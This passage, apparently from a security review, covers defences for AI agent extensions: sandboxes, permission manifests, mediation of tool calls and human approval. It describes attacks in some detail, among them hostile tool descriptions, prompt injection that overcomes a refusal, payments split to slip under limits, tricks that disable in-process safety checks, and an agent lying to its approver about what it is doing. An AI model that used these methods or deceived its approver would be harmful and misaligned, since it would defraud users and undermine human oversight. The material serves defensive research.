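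The delay is small. A call that needs one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds with the researchers' own tools. Four unmodified official MCP servers gave the same output in 780 calls, apart from clock readings, and their median times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. Labelling the documents and destinations is a larger burden. A tool that keeps information only in its own memory will also lose it after every call.

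The method covers only disclosure, so a hostile invoice reader could still return a false account number or send a harmful command to a permitted service.

### Remote servers

If the invoice reader runs on the publisher's machines, the bookkeeper can't pin it, hash its code or run it in separate copies. The host can still hash the tool list and ask for a new approval when a name, description or schema changes. That would catch a new `pay_invoice` tool, but it would miss a remote equivalent of the line added to postmark-mcp.

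As a fallback, Aun and colleagues treat every reply from a remote server as if it contained the most sensitive data the server is allowed to receive. They tested this with a remote tool that repeated data from earlier calls. Labels based only on the current call let two planted strings reach a public destination, while the stricter labels let none through. The stricter labels also blocked three public posts involving a well-behaved remote tool, whereas the current-call labels blocked one.

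This controls where the replies go next, but the operator can still do anything with the documents it has received. Zhou describes hardware that can attest which code a machine ran, but discusses it in the context of language models and notes that most hosted model services don't offer it. For now, the bookkeeper's main protection is to choose carefully which documents to send.

### The cost of delaying urgent fixes

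Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. If the approved invoice reader has a command-injection bug, the host will refuse the corrected version until somebody approves it, and attackers may learn about the bug from the fix.

Waiting ten days before accepting any update would have allowed time for a warning in one of the two 2025 cases but delayed a security fix in the other. The harmful version of postmark-mcp appeared on 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, before the ten days were up. Cursor's fix came out on 29 July, and the same policy would have delayed it until 8 August. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), appeared on 1 August, so users would have been exposed to a published flaw for a week. Waiting also works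 only if other people install the update first and somebody examines it.

A fast track for security fixes needs a trustworthy way to identify them, because a hostile publisher can call any release a security fix. A registry or a company's security team could review the changes from version A to version B once, then approve B's hash for everyone. If the flaw is serious, the host can switch off version A until the review is finished, which leaves the bookkeeper without the tool for a day or two.

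Going back to an earlier version can be difficult too. Under Metere's rule that version numbers only go up, a host that has encountered a malicious version B will refuse to reinstall the earlier version A. An honest publisher can release A's code again under a higher number, but a hostile one won't, so the host's operator needs a way to override the rule.

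## Limiting what a loaded extension can reach

The invoice reader can pass every check, remain unchanged since the bookkeeper approved it and still be malicious. Least privilege limits the damage by giving each program only the access its job requires. Isolation enforces that limit from outside the program, usually in the operating system, so the program's code can't lift it. If the invoice reader can open only one folder, it can't read passwords saved elsewhere, whether its author is a thief, its code has a flaw or the model has followed an instruction in a PDF.

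*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need the protection operating systems already provide. In an operating system, programs have to ask a protected core, the kernel, for access to files and devices, so the system doesn't have to rely on its users to behave well. In the analogy, the model is the untrusted user, skills are the programs and the host is the kernel. But many current agents run the model's loop, the tools and file access at the same level of privilege, and some of their security rules exist only as text in the prompt.

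### File, process, network and credential limits

File limits let a program see only part of the disk. For example, the invoice folder can be read-only and the bookkeeper's other files hidden. Li and colleagues suggest making the agent's configuration files read-only too, and requiring explicit confirmation for any change.

Process limits hide other running programs from the extension and restrict which programs it can start. They must also apply to every program it starts, because the extension could use an unrestricted command line to bypass the other limits.

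Network limits allow connections only to listed destinations. Pirch and colleagues warn that these limits must cover every route out, including email, messaging accounts and shell commands, because an attacker will use any route left open.

Credential limits protect the passwords and keys in environment variables. If a host passes all its variables to every extension, each extension also receives keys meant for others. The host can instead give each extension only the variables it needs, or keep credentials where the agent can't read them directly.

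None of these limits affects the code of a remote invoice reader, which runs on another machine.

### A permission manifest for the invoice reader

A permission manifest lists the access an extension needs in a form that a host can enforce. Suppose the invoice reader runs locally and uses an outside text-recognition service for scanned pages. A simplified manifest, with permission names from a system called AgentBound, could be:

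```json
{
  "description": "Reads PDF invoices and returns the payment details",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ]
}
```

The permissions are general because the developer doesn't know where the bookkeeper keeps invoices. When the server first starts, the bookkeeper narrows them to reading the invoice folder and connecting to the text-recognition service.

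The bookkeeper then asks about a bill, and the model calls `read_invoice` with the location of `march.pdf`. The operating system lets the server open the file because it is in the permitted folder, and the server returns the amount due.

Next, hidden code in the server tries to open the file that holds the browser's saved passwords. That file isn't visible inside the sandbox, so the request fails.

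### AgentBound

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for MCP servers. They took 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matched them to Android permissions. They then removed permissions that apply only to phones, merged overlapping ones and added others for desktop needs such as environment variables. The final list has 18 permissions, including ones for files, commands, the network, the camera and the clipboard.

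Language models draft the manifest, and the developer corrects it. GPT-5 mini writes five separate drafts from the server's code and documentation, giving a reason for every permission, and GPT-5 merges them. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers and found that 83% needed network access, 80% read environment variables and 74% read files. Because most servers need each of these permissions, a manifest that lists them only in general terms blocks little for a typical server. Most of the protection comes from narrowing the permissions to particular folders and addresses.

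The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests were accurate, but this figure is based on only 21 manifests. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to review their manifests, but 71 didn't respond and four cases were still under discussion. Developers accepted 17 of the remaining 21 and rejected four.

In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. These agreed with the generated ones on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96%. Many of those agreements were easy, because most servers don't need a camera or a microphone. The complete manifests matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most differences were permissions that the model had left out, which is the safer kind of error because it breaks a feature instead of exposing data.

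As with SkillFortify, someone still has to judge whether the declared access is acceptable, because an accurate manifest for a malicious server will list whatever access the attack needs.

To enforce the policy, AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network. The server needs no changes. AgentBound makes the permitted folders and environment variables available, looks up the network address of each permitted destination and sets a firewall to block all others. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run. The current version controls files, environment variables and the network in detail, but fine control over devices such as the camera would need additional software.

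AgentBound downloads and installs the server's package before it sets the firewall, so an installation script could send out any invoices already visible in the container. OX Security's findings on code that runs during installation or loading suggest that attackers may well use this gap.

The researchers first tested a server they had written to steal an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it to an outside address. With file access limited as well, it couldn't read the key.

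They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five and stopped one in part.

| Server | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and weather (2 servers) | The code switches to an attacker's address while running | Both stopped, because the address was not on the list |
| Time | The tool's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server | Not stopped, because the time server used no forbidden resource |
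| WeChat | A specially worded input changes a database query | Not stopped, because the server needs that database |
| Security challenges (10 servers) | Various, including hostile descriptions, a description that changes after approval, and misuse of files and commands | Six stopped, three not stopped, one stopped in part |

For the four named servers, the researchers used manifests generated from the original, benign versions. These tests therefore resemble a hijacked release more than a case where a publisher is hostile from the start and writes the manifest to suit the attack.

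Bühler and colleagues exclude attacks that only manipulate the model's reasoning or answers. AgentBound also can't stop misuse of permitted access, and an attacker who finds a flaw in Docker or the operating system's kernel could escape the container.

Starting a server in AgentBound took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer than starting it normally, not counting download and installation. Once the server was running, common operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 on Linux. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason to leave the sandbox off.

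### Running tools in WebAssembly

When AgentBound blocked only the network, the server that had read the SSH key could still have leaked it, but only by including it in its reply to the host. The key would then have entered the model's context, and an agent with an email tool might have sent it on.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that tests tools for this kind of leak. The scanner, called SandScope in the paper's current version, can run tools in WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside another program. A WebAssembly tool can't open a file or connect to the internet unless the surrounding program gives it access. SandScope gives the tool one directory and a few environment variables, and denies or controls network access by default. It plants distinctive strings in the files, variables and inputs, calls the tool, and searches for those strings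 in the text the model would read. It can recognise a string after a simple change such as reversible text encoding, but not after encryption.

SandScope gave the right result for 28 of 30 test programs. It raised no false alarms, and the two programs it missed imitated malware contacting its operator. Half of the 30 ran in WebAssembly. The other half ran as ordinary programs, as did most of the real MCP servers tested. Running a server as an ordinary program doesn't contain it if it is hostile, so the researchers recommend adding Docker or a similar sandbox around it.

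Of 100 popular MCP repositories, 35 completed a basic test. In more thorough tests of 33 of these, 12 returned planted strings in their replies. Some of these leaks were harmless, such as an error message that repeated the user's input, but one tool returned a planted secret from an environment variable.

SandScope is an audit tool for use before adoption, so it doesn't protect the bookkeeper during ordinary work. Its lasting contribution is treating the tool's reply as a place where secrets can leak, which file and network limits alone don't cover.

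### What skills declare and what they can do

A host can base a sandbox on an extension's declaration only if the declaration is accurate. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) compared declarations with abilities in 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read each skill's files and inferred what the skill could make an agent do. About half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. Only 5.4% of the skills were judged suspicious or malicious.

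In Claude Code, the skill format's optional list of tools grants access without restricting it, unlike the manifest above. Listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt but leaves every other tool available. The list also has no way to specify credentials or environment variables.

Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could read, 770 had such a list. They compared each list with the inferred abilities:

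- 166 lists matched.
- 300 left out at least one ability.
- 147 included at least one ability the skill didn't appear to need.
- 157 had both kinds of error.

Fewer than 3% of the readable skills had a list that matched their inferred abilities. Leaving out a tool the skill uses makes the skill look narrower than it is, but the prompt for that tool still appears. Listing a tool the skill doesn't need removes a prompt for no benefit.

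The researchers also ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox. They recorded outbound requests from 286 skills and reads of credentials from 344. They recorded shell commands and environment reads from 518 each, which is also the number of skills whose files a second model had analysed. In a smaller group with control runs, both actions appeared in every run, including the controls, so the two counts may reflect the test setup more than the skills. A comparison among the skills that declared their abilities is more useful, although the test setup may have affected it too. Of the 91 that used at least one comparable ability during the test, 54 used one that they had not declared.

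Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has validated it. The abilities are also only what a model inferred from the files. But the small number of declarations doesn't depend on those inferences, and it is enough to show that hosts can't build sandboxes from what skill authors currently provide.

MCP servers have a similar problem. Tan and colleagues found network activity in four of 33 servers whose tool descriptions gave no sign of it. Another 14 described abilities that implied network access but didn't use them during the test.

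Skills are harder to confine than MCP servers, because a sandbox around a skill's scripts does not restrict the actions that the agent takes with its own tools. A sandbox around the whole agent restricts those actions too, but every skill inside it shares the same access.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents, all of which can load third-party skills. OpenClaw prioritises features, while IronClaw, an alternative, focuses on security and runs some tools in WebAssembly. Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. The table leaves out attacks that didn't apply to a particular agent.

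| Aim of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users or skills, or alter memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected code, settings or credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Contact an unauthorised person or address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
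| Tamper with logs or evade an audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Successful attacks** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference in the third row. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and failed all five tests. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is also off by default, and it stopped all five. A small gap was enough for an attacker to change IronClaw's settings or extract NemoClaw's system prompt.

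Eleven of the 16 attacks came from a person messaging the agent. The other five used a malicious skill, and all five worked on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw. NemoClaw's outer sandbox protected the computer from the agent, but it didn't stop one skill from reading another's data or altering the agent's memory.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, and the choice of model affected the results. With GPT-5.5, five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, although the researchers didn't adapt their prompts to the new model. On IronClaw, six attacks succeeded, compared with seven in the main tests. A model that refuses harmful requests reduces harm, but a better-worded prompt may change its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, but a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal.

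### Isolating the model's context

An operating system gives each process its own memory, and processes exchange data through defined channels. None of the four agents deliberately separates the model's context in this way, so hostile text from one tool can influence a later action even if every tool runs in its own sandbox.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool or skill a fresh context with only the data it needs, and labelling text with its origin. They didn't build this, but the invoice reader shows how it could work:

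1. The host starts a separate model session that receives one invoice and has no tools for paying or sending.
2. That session extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account.
3. The host checks that each value has the right form and passes only those four values to the main agent.

The main agent never reads the invoice's small print, so an instruction there can't directly trigger a payment. Separate contexts could also keep the currency converter's hostile description out of the model's context while it prepares a call to `pay_invoice`, which would address the kind of attack that got past AgentBound through the time server.

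This separation has gaps too. Text in the invoice could still cause the first session to return a false account number in the correct format, and a free-text field such as the supplier's name could contain a short instruction. The main agent also loses details that might matter, such as a note about a disputed charge.

The skill format has an optional field, `context: fork`, for requesting that the host run a skill in a separate context. Li and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't require hosts to honour this request. A separate context also gives little protection if the model can still use every tool within it.

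### Broad access and permitted channels

The main objection to isolation is that useful extensions often need broad access. Li and colleagues give the example of a document-processing skill that reads and writes files throughout a project. A strict sandbox would stop it from working. They suggest matching the level of isolation to what each skill declares, but most skills don't have such declarations.

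A host can narrow access for each task. AgentBound prompts the user for approval again when a server needs different folders on each run. This suits a bookkeeper who works in one folder, but someone who changes projects every hour will see many more prompts and may start approving them without reading.

An extension with narrow access can still send data out through the channels it is allowed to use. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga demonstrated a skill on skills.sh that posed as a testing tool. After four user interactions, it sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server, and the audit log stayed empty. Limiting file access would have done little, because a testing tool has good reason to read the code. Limiting network access would have helped unless the developer had already approved that server for another purpose. In the earlier test, the salary sheet left through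 an approved service of this kind, which was used for text recognition.

A permitted channel can also bring hostile text in. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files contained nothing malicious but told the agent to consult an outside documentation page. After the skill passed review, they served hostile instructions from that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. A network limit that allowed the documentation site would have let those instructions through.

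How much a correctly configured sandbox protects the bookkeeper depends on the kind of loss. The table applies only if the sandbox has no exploitable flaw.

| Possible loss | Effect of the sandbox |
|---|---|
| The invoice reader's code copies saved passwords | Prevented if the passwords are outside its permitted files and variables |
| The code deletes or encrypts files | Prevented if it has only read access |
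| The code sends invoices to an attacker | Prevented for unlisted addresses, but not through a permitted service |
| An outsider exploits a flaw to run commands | Reduced to what the invoice reader can reach |
| An instruction in an invoice triggers a payment through another tool | Not prevented |
| The invoice reader returns a false account number | Not prevented |

The last two losses need other controls, such as context isolation or a rule that checks each payment.

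Optional isolation protects only users who turn it on and set it up correctly. Pirch and colleagues used recommended settings where they could because a typical user would have those, and they argue that security shouldn't require expert knowledge. Developers also have less reason to make their extensions work with limited access if most users run them without a sandbox. Someone who turns the sandbox on may then find that an extension breaks, and turn the sandbox off again.

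An attacker can encourage users to switch off a sandbox that appears to be stopping a tool from working. This is probably easier than persuading them to install malware, which attackers did with the ClawHavoc skills.

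## Deciding whether each tool call may proceed

A sandbox cannot distinguish a payment the bookkeeper wants from one prompted by a hostile invoice, because both use a permitted tool. Telling them apart requires mediation, which means passing every tool call through a component that can allow, change or refuse it.

Mediation is complete when the component decides on every call before it takes effect and the agent has no way to bypass the component. If a host requests a decision on a payment after sending the money, the decision comes too late to stop it. The agent can also bypass a check on `pay_invoice` if the host lets it reach the same bank from the command line.

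### Host, gateway or kernel

The host has the most information for deciding whether a call may proceed, including the bookkeeper's request and the tool descriptions. It also handles both MCP calls and the commands that skills prompt. But many hosts run their safety checks as a library inside the same program as the agent, where other code can undo them. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways to do this without exploiting a bug in the library. The code can leave out the line that loads the library, replace the checking function with one that approves everything, or change the verdict to "allowed" before the host reads it. A model that only writes text can't do any of this directly, because it requires code running with the host's privileges. A malicious plugin may have those privileges.

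A gateway is a separate program, often on a separate machine, so code inside the host can't rewrite it. A company can also use it to apply one policy to all its employees' agents. However, a gateway covers only the traffic routed through it. A local invoice reader normally exchanges messages with the host directly, and the agent's own shell commands don't pass through an MCP gateway.

The operating system's kernel can also stop a local server that acts without any tool call. But an ordinary kernel receives requests such as "open this file" or "connect to this address", which reveal little about whether a payment is correct.

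None of these placements controls what a remote server does with a call it receives. Even a local server can change a call's effect after the host has approved it, as postmark-mcp did by adding a hidden recipient to each email.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The simplest policies judge one call at a time. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, a rule triggered by a payment could require the user's confirmation if the amount is above a limit. The paper applied the language to agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. Progent, another 2025 system, also checks tool calls against written rules before they run.

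Later tests exposed a weakness in threshold rules. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated a hostile agent that split a large payment into pieces below the limit. The attack succeeded every time when the policy checked each payment separately, and never when it also limited the total over a period. The tests used the researchers' own gateway rather than AgentSpec, but any rule that checks only individual amounts has the same weakness, and fixing it requires some record of earlier calls.

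A security automaton provides that memory. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define one for MCP as

E = (Q, q₀, Λ, δ, γ).

Q is a finite set of states, which are the automaton's only memory, and q₀ is the starting state. Λ is the set of possible actions. The transition function δ maps the current state and an action to the next state. The enforcement function γ maps the same two inputs to a decision to allow the action, suppress it, or modify it by substituting another action.

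Suppose the bookkeeper's firm requires approval for anything the agent sends to an outside address after reading private data. The automaton needs only three states to enforce this policy. It starts in CLEAN, moves to PRIVATE when the agent reads private data, and moves to APPROVED when a person permits one outside message.

| Current state | Agent reads private data | Agent sends to an outside address | Person approves a message |
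|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | Allow, go to PRIVATE | Allow, stay in CLEAN | Allow, stay in CLEAN |
| PRIVATE | Allow, stay in PRIVATE | Modify: ask the person instead, stay in PRIVATE | Allow, go to APPROVED |
| APPROVED | Allow, go to PRIVATE | Allow, go to PRIVATE | Allow, stay in APPROVED |

The agent looks up an exchange rate on an outside website, which the automaton allows in the CLEAN state. It then opens the salary sheet, and the state becomes PRIVATE. When it tries to email the firm's outside accountant, γ(PRIVATE, send) = modify(ask), so the bookkeeper gets a question and the email isn't sent. The bookkeeper agrees, the agent tries again, and the email goes out. The state returns to PRIVATE, so if the agent then tries to follow an instruction in an invoice to email the sheet to somebody else, the bookkeeper gets another question.

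The policy depends on somebody labelling private files and outside addresses correctly. It also requires approval too often. The salary sheet stays in the model's context, so the automaton never returns to CLEAN during the session, and even another exchange-rate lookup needs approval.

A more serious flaw is that APPROVED doesn't record which message the person approved. An agent could get approval to email the accountant and then email an attacker instead. The component therefore has to store the approved call along with the state.

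Acharya and Gupta have not built or tested their framework. They report that it covers 21 of 23 kinds of attack, but they base this count on the design alone. Their estimated delay of 4 to 9 milliseconds per call comes mostly from figures for individual components.

### Governed MCP

Son did build a decision point, in the kernel of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. Agents run there in WebAssembly, so they can reach only what the kernel provides. A tool call has to pass six layers:

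1. The call has the form that the tool's schema requires.
2. The agent's trust level is high enough for the tool.
3. The agent has not exceeded a rate limit.
4. The call contains no known injection phrases or suspicious encodings.
5. A language model judges whether the call is dangerous.
6. The call breaks none of 12 fixed principles.

The fifth layer compares the scores the model gives to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word, without waiting for a written answer. If "Dangerous" scores higher with confidence above 0.90, the kernel refuses the call. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it allows the call and logs a warning. If the model is unavailable, the kernel refuses every call.

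Son labelled 101 tool calls, 37 as dangerous and 64 as harmless, and tested the system on them. It blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and nine of the harmless ones. Without the model's judgement, it blocked only ten of the 37, which is strong evidence that these fixed rules were not enough. One dangerous call that got through looked like ordinary tidying but hid every file in a website's folder by renaming it.

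In one test, the system blocked nine of 64 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 14%. In a larger test of 260 operating-system actions, it blocked none of the 84 harmless ones and missed seven of the 176 dangerous ones. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless actions the test includes, and neither test included a bookkeeper's ordinary work.

The model accounts for almost all the delay. The other layers and the log took about 11 microseconds per call, while a judgement from the default model took 358 milliseconds. The system makes these judgements one at a time, which limits it to about 2.8 calls per second.

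Son also listed the routes from an agent to the rest of the system, to test whether mediation was complete. Of the 59 routes, 43 pass through a decision. Ten others only read harmless information or touch nothing that needs protection. The remaining six, including routes for fetching data and sending messages, reach real resources without a check. Son has withdrawn an earlier claim that the system mediated all 123 routes.

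Putting the check in the kernel defeats the three tricks used against in-process libraries, provided that the kernel and the WebAssembly sandbox have no exploitable flaws. But few people can use this approach because it requires a different operating system.

### How a permission check can come too late

Even a correct permission check can fail if the host runs it too late. Suppose the bookkeeper installs a skill, and the host unpacks it, runs its set-up script and then asks for permission to load it. If the bookkeeper refuses, the host won't load the skill, but the script has already run with the bookkeeper's rights. Asking for permission before running the script fixes this.

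The gap between check and use described earlier can also occur within a single call. For example, the host may confirm that `march.pdf` is in the invoice folder, but before the host opens it, another program replaces it with a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. If the link points to a password file, the host opens that file even though it checked only the invoice. A safer host opens the file once, checks what it has opened and reads from that same open file.

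In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in OpenClaw's source code. They collected 446 security advisories that its maintainers published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and for which the vulnerable code was still available. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which an action gets past a permission check. Another 15 concerned symbolic links, and 10 concerned gaps between a check and its use. The researchers describe permission checks that run after the action but don't count them separately. The total depends on how closely people have examined OpenClaw as well as how many flaws it had, so it doesn't show how OpenClaw compares with other hosts.

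Ordinary code scanners missed most of these flaws. On 217 advisories set aside for testing, one scanner found 22% and another found 14%. Adding rules written for agent hosts raised these figures to 67% and 75%. The scoring was generous, since any alert in a file that the fix changed counted as a detection. With the added rules, each scanner raised more than 3,400 alerts on OpenClaw's current code, and only six of the 50 that the researchers examined were correct. Such rules can guide a review, but a developer would have to read about eight alerts for each real problem.

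### How many hosts ask a person

Many hosts leave the decision to the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found approval steps in 15 production systems, out of 21 surveyed according to Kodathala and colleagues. Most of the 15 request approval for individual actions, such as each terminal command in Manus or each call to an outside service in ChatGPT Actions. Some allow more than a yes or no, such as Devin, a coding agent that lets the user comment on a plan before work starts.

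The share is much lower among open-source hosts. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 MCP hosts on GitHub in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. Only 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until a person answers, while 77.2% let the user choose in advance which servers or tools are active, after which the model can call them freely. The other 20.0% had neither control. One host, NextChat, sends the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it.

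The two figures describe different populations. The survey covers production systems, while the GitHub collection includes any suitable project with at least ten stars and weights small and popular projects equally. About 31% of the collection are developer tools or infrastructure rather than assistants for end users. A language model did most of the classification, but its labels matched the researchers' in more than 96% of the cases they compared. The 37.2% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of open-source hosts that have an approval step, but not of the share of users whose host has one.

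### What the person sees

An approval prompt helps only if it describes the action accurately, and in some designs the untrusted party writes the description. In MCP, a server can ask the user for input through the host, a feature called elicitation. Kodathala and colleagues found that the official Python SDK passes on the server's message unchanged, including invisible characters that could push text off the screen. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through once the user accepted. A bookkeeper could see "Pay the March invoice?" in either case. The specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so the finding applies to servers that use the ordinary form.

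A host can avoid this by building the prompt from the call itself. The researchers compared the two approaches with an email attack, in which the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss and the agent added a hidden copy to an attacker. The agent's own description of the action matched the request, while a card made from the call listed both recipients. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the action when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

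Such a card would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the hidden recipient was not in the call. It also can't reveal that an invoice is forged. If a supplier's PDF contains an attacker's bank account, the card will show that account accurately, and the bookkeeper will catch the fraud only by comparing the account with the firm's records. A warning that the firm has never paid this account would help.

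### Whether the approval fits the action

When an agent pauses for approval, the host usually saves the proposed call and resumes once the person has answered. If the call is a payment and someone changes the saved account number before the host resumes, the host may pay the new account under the old approval. The attacker needs write access to the saved data, so this is a danger mainly when several services or people, or the agent itself, have that access.

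In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten programs and toolkits for building or running agents. They replaced the model with a stand-in so that the model's choices wouldn't affect the results. Some toolkits offer two approval mechanisms, and others lack one of the features tested, so the number of mechanisms varies between rows of the table.

| What the researchers tested | Mechanisms measured | Result |
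|---|---|---|
| Whether the action can change after approval | 8 | Three prevented it, one prevented it in part, and four allowed it |
| Whether one approval can run an action twice | 7 | Two prevented it, and five allowed it if somebody restored an earlier state of the run |
| Whether the program limits a flood of requests in one run | 7 | None did |

The OpenAI Agents SDK was among the programs that prevented a change to the inputs, because it ties each approval to one exact set of them. LangGraph and Agno ran whatever inputs were in the saved state when the approval arrived. An earlier report had listed this flaw in Agno up to version 3.0.9, but the researchers reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. In five of the programs, the model could raise 20 requests at once in a single turn.

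These results describe the mechanisms that the toolkits supply, and a careful developer can add protections. The researchers reviewed OpenClaw's code without running it, and they did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The audit is therefore good evidence about the toolkits developers use to build agents, but much weaker evidence about the best-known finished products.

The same team built a gateway, called ASU, that binds approval to the action. With `pay_invoice`, it works like this:

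1. The agent proposes a payment. The gateway, on a machine that the agent can't control, writes the call in a standard form, Δ, with every recipient, amount and other input.
2. It computes h = SHA-256(Δ), using the hash function described earlier, and produces an approval card from Δ.
3. The bookkeeper reads the card on a phone. The phone signs a message that contains h and a number for use only once.
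4. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored Δ, ignoring any new version from the agent.

A call Δ′ can run under this approval only if SHA-256(Δ′) equals the approved hash h. Changing the account number changes the hash, so the approval no longer matches. A second attempt with the same approval fails because the gateway has already used it.

In simulations, attacks that changed or reused an approved call always succeeded when the approval was tied only to the session, and never succeeded against ASU. When the agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw the agent's own description and 3% if the approver saw the card. This comparison assumes that the approver checks the card against the task. The card also includes the agent's explanation, marked as untrusted. When a simulated approver believed that explanation, attacks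 still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the rate to 5%.

The researchers also proved that only approved actions can run, under three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the card, an attacker can't register a device in the person's name, and the page displays the card accurately. Requiring a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, but no experiment attacked that computer's display. The phone's advantage is that its approval doesn't depend on the computer being secure.

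Users may also want one approval to cover similar actions, which ASU can offer with fixed recipients and a limit on amounts. With a simulated approver who reads the card but sometimes misses a detail, these broader approvals cut the success rate of one attack from 20% to zero. But with an approver who accepts 30% of requests without reading them, they raised the rate to 70%, because one careless approval covered several later actions.

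### Approval fatigue and automatic approvers

The best argument for asking the bookkeeper is that they have information not in the call. An automatic check can detect that an account number is new, but the bookkeeper may remember the supplier phoning to say it had changed banks, or know that the firm never ordered the goods.

The main argument against permission requests is that fatigue soon stops people from reading them closely, as some participants in Song and colleagues' study admitted. An attacker can exploit this by sending many requests and waiting for one careless approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this flooding always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials when it was limited.

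The team also simulated people who become more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system requested approval for everything, 62% when it never did, and 31% when it did so only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under the selective policy came from actions it allowed without a prompt. The researchers chose the rates at which their simulated people tire and make mistakes, and the ranking of the policies changes with those choices. The figures show how fatigue could cancel the benefit of extra prompts, but they don't measure how real people behave.

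Some hosts now have a model, instead of a person, decide whether to approve tool calls. Kodathala and colleagues cite Claude Code, where Anthropic has made an "auto mode" the default, as an example. A model doesn't tire, but its decisions, like a person's, depend on what it is shown. Across 23 attacks, the 15 models caught 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a card made from the call.

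With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests. Most of these refusals occurred because the test cards contained placeholder text where a real message would be. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2%. The 98% figure is also limited because the researchers wrote the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could try many wordings against the same model until one worked.

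The evidence favours dividing the decisions among rules, a model and a person. Rules can settle the clear cases, such as refusing access to a password file, and a model can review routine actions from an accurate card. The bookkeeper then makes only the few decisions that depend on outside knowledge, such as the first payment to a new account. This need not involve many prompts, as ASU's policy averaged 0.75 per task on 97 harmless test tasks. But a person has to be able to trust the prompts that remain, so binding and honest display become more important as the number of prompts falls.

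### Delivering controls through the host

A user with no security training is unlikely to assemble a sandbox, a scanner and a set of tool rules. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested whether the host could supply them. Gore added these three controls to Pi, an open-source coding agent, and packaged the result as SHarD, which a developer can install with one command. In SHarD, the operating system limits the agent's access to files and the network, a scanner checks skills before installation, and settings block chosen tools.

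Gore ran 23 tests on SHarD, on Pi without the controls, and on Claude Code and Codex with and without controls. SHarD's adjusted score was 100%, equal to that of the better of the two commercial agents with controls. The controls therefore worked as well inside the packaged host as when Gore installed them separately.

The tests check only whether each control works at a basic level. They use known attacks and planted secrets, so a perfect score doesn't mean SHarD would stop a determined attacker. Gore also tried filters that remove hostile text before the model reads it, but left them out because they disrupted the agents too much. So SHarD's controls would limit what a hostile document could make the agent do, but wouldn't stop the model from reading it.

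Distributing controls through the host works best when the developers of a popular host adopt them, because existing users can then receive the controls in an update. A separate secure host protects only the people who switch to it, not those who stay with one of the open-source hosts that have neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools.

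## How to measure the delay between adoption and defence

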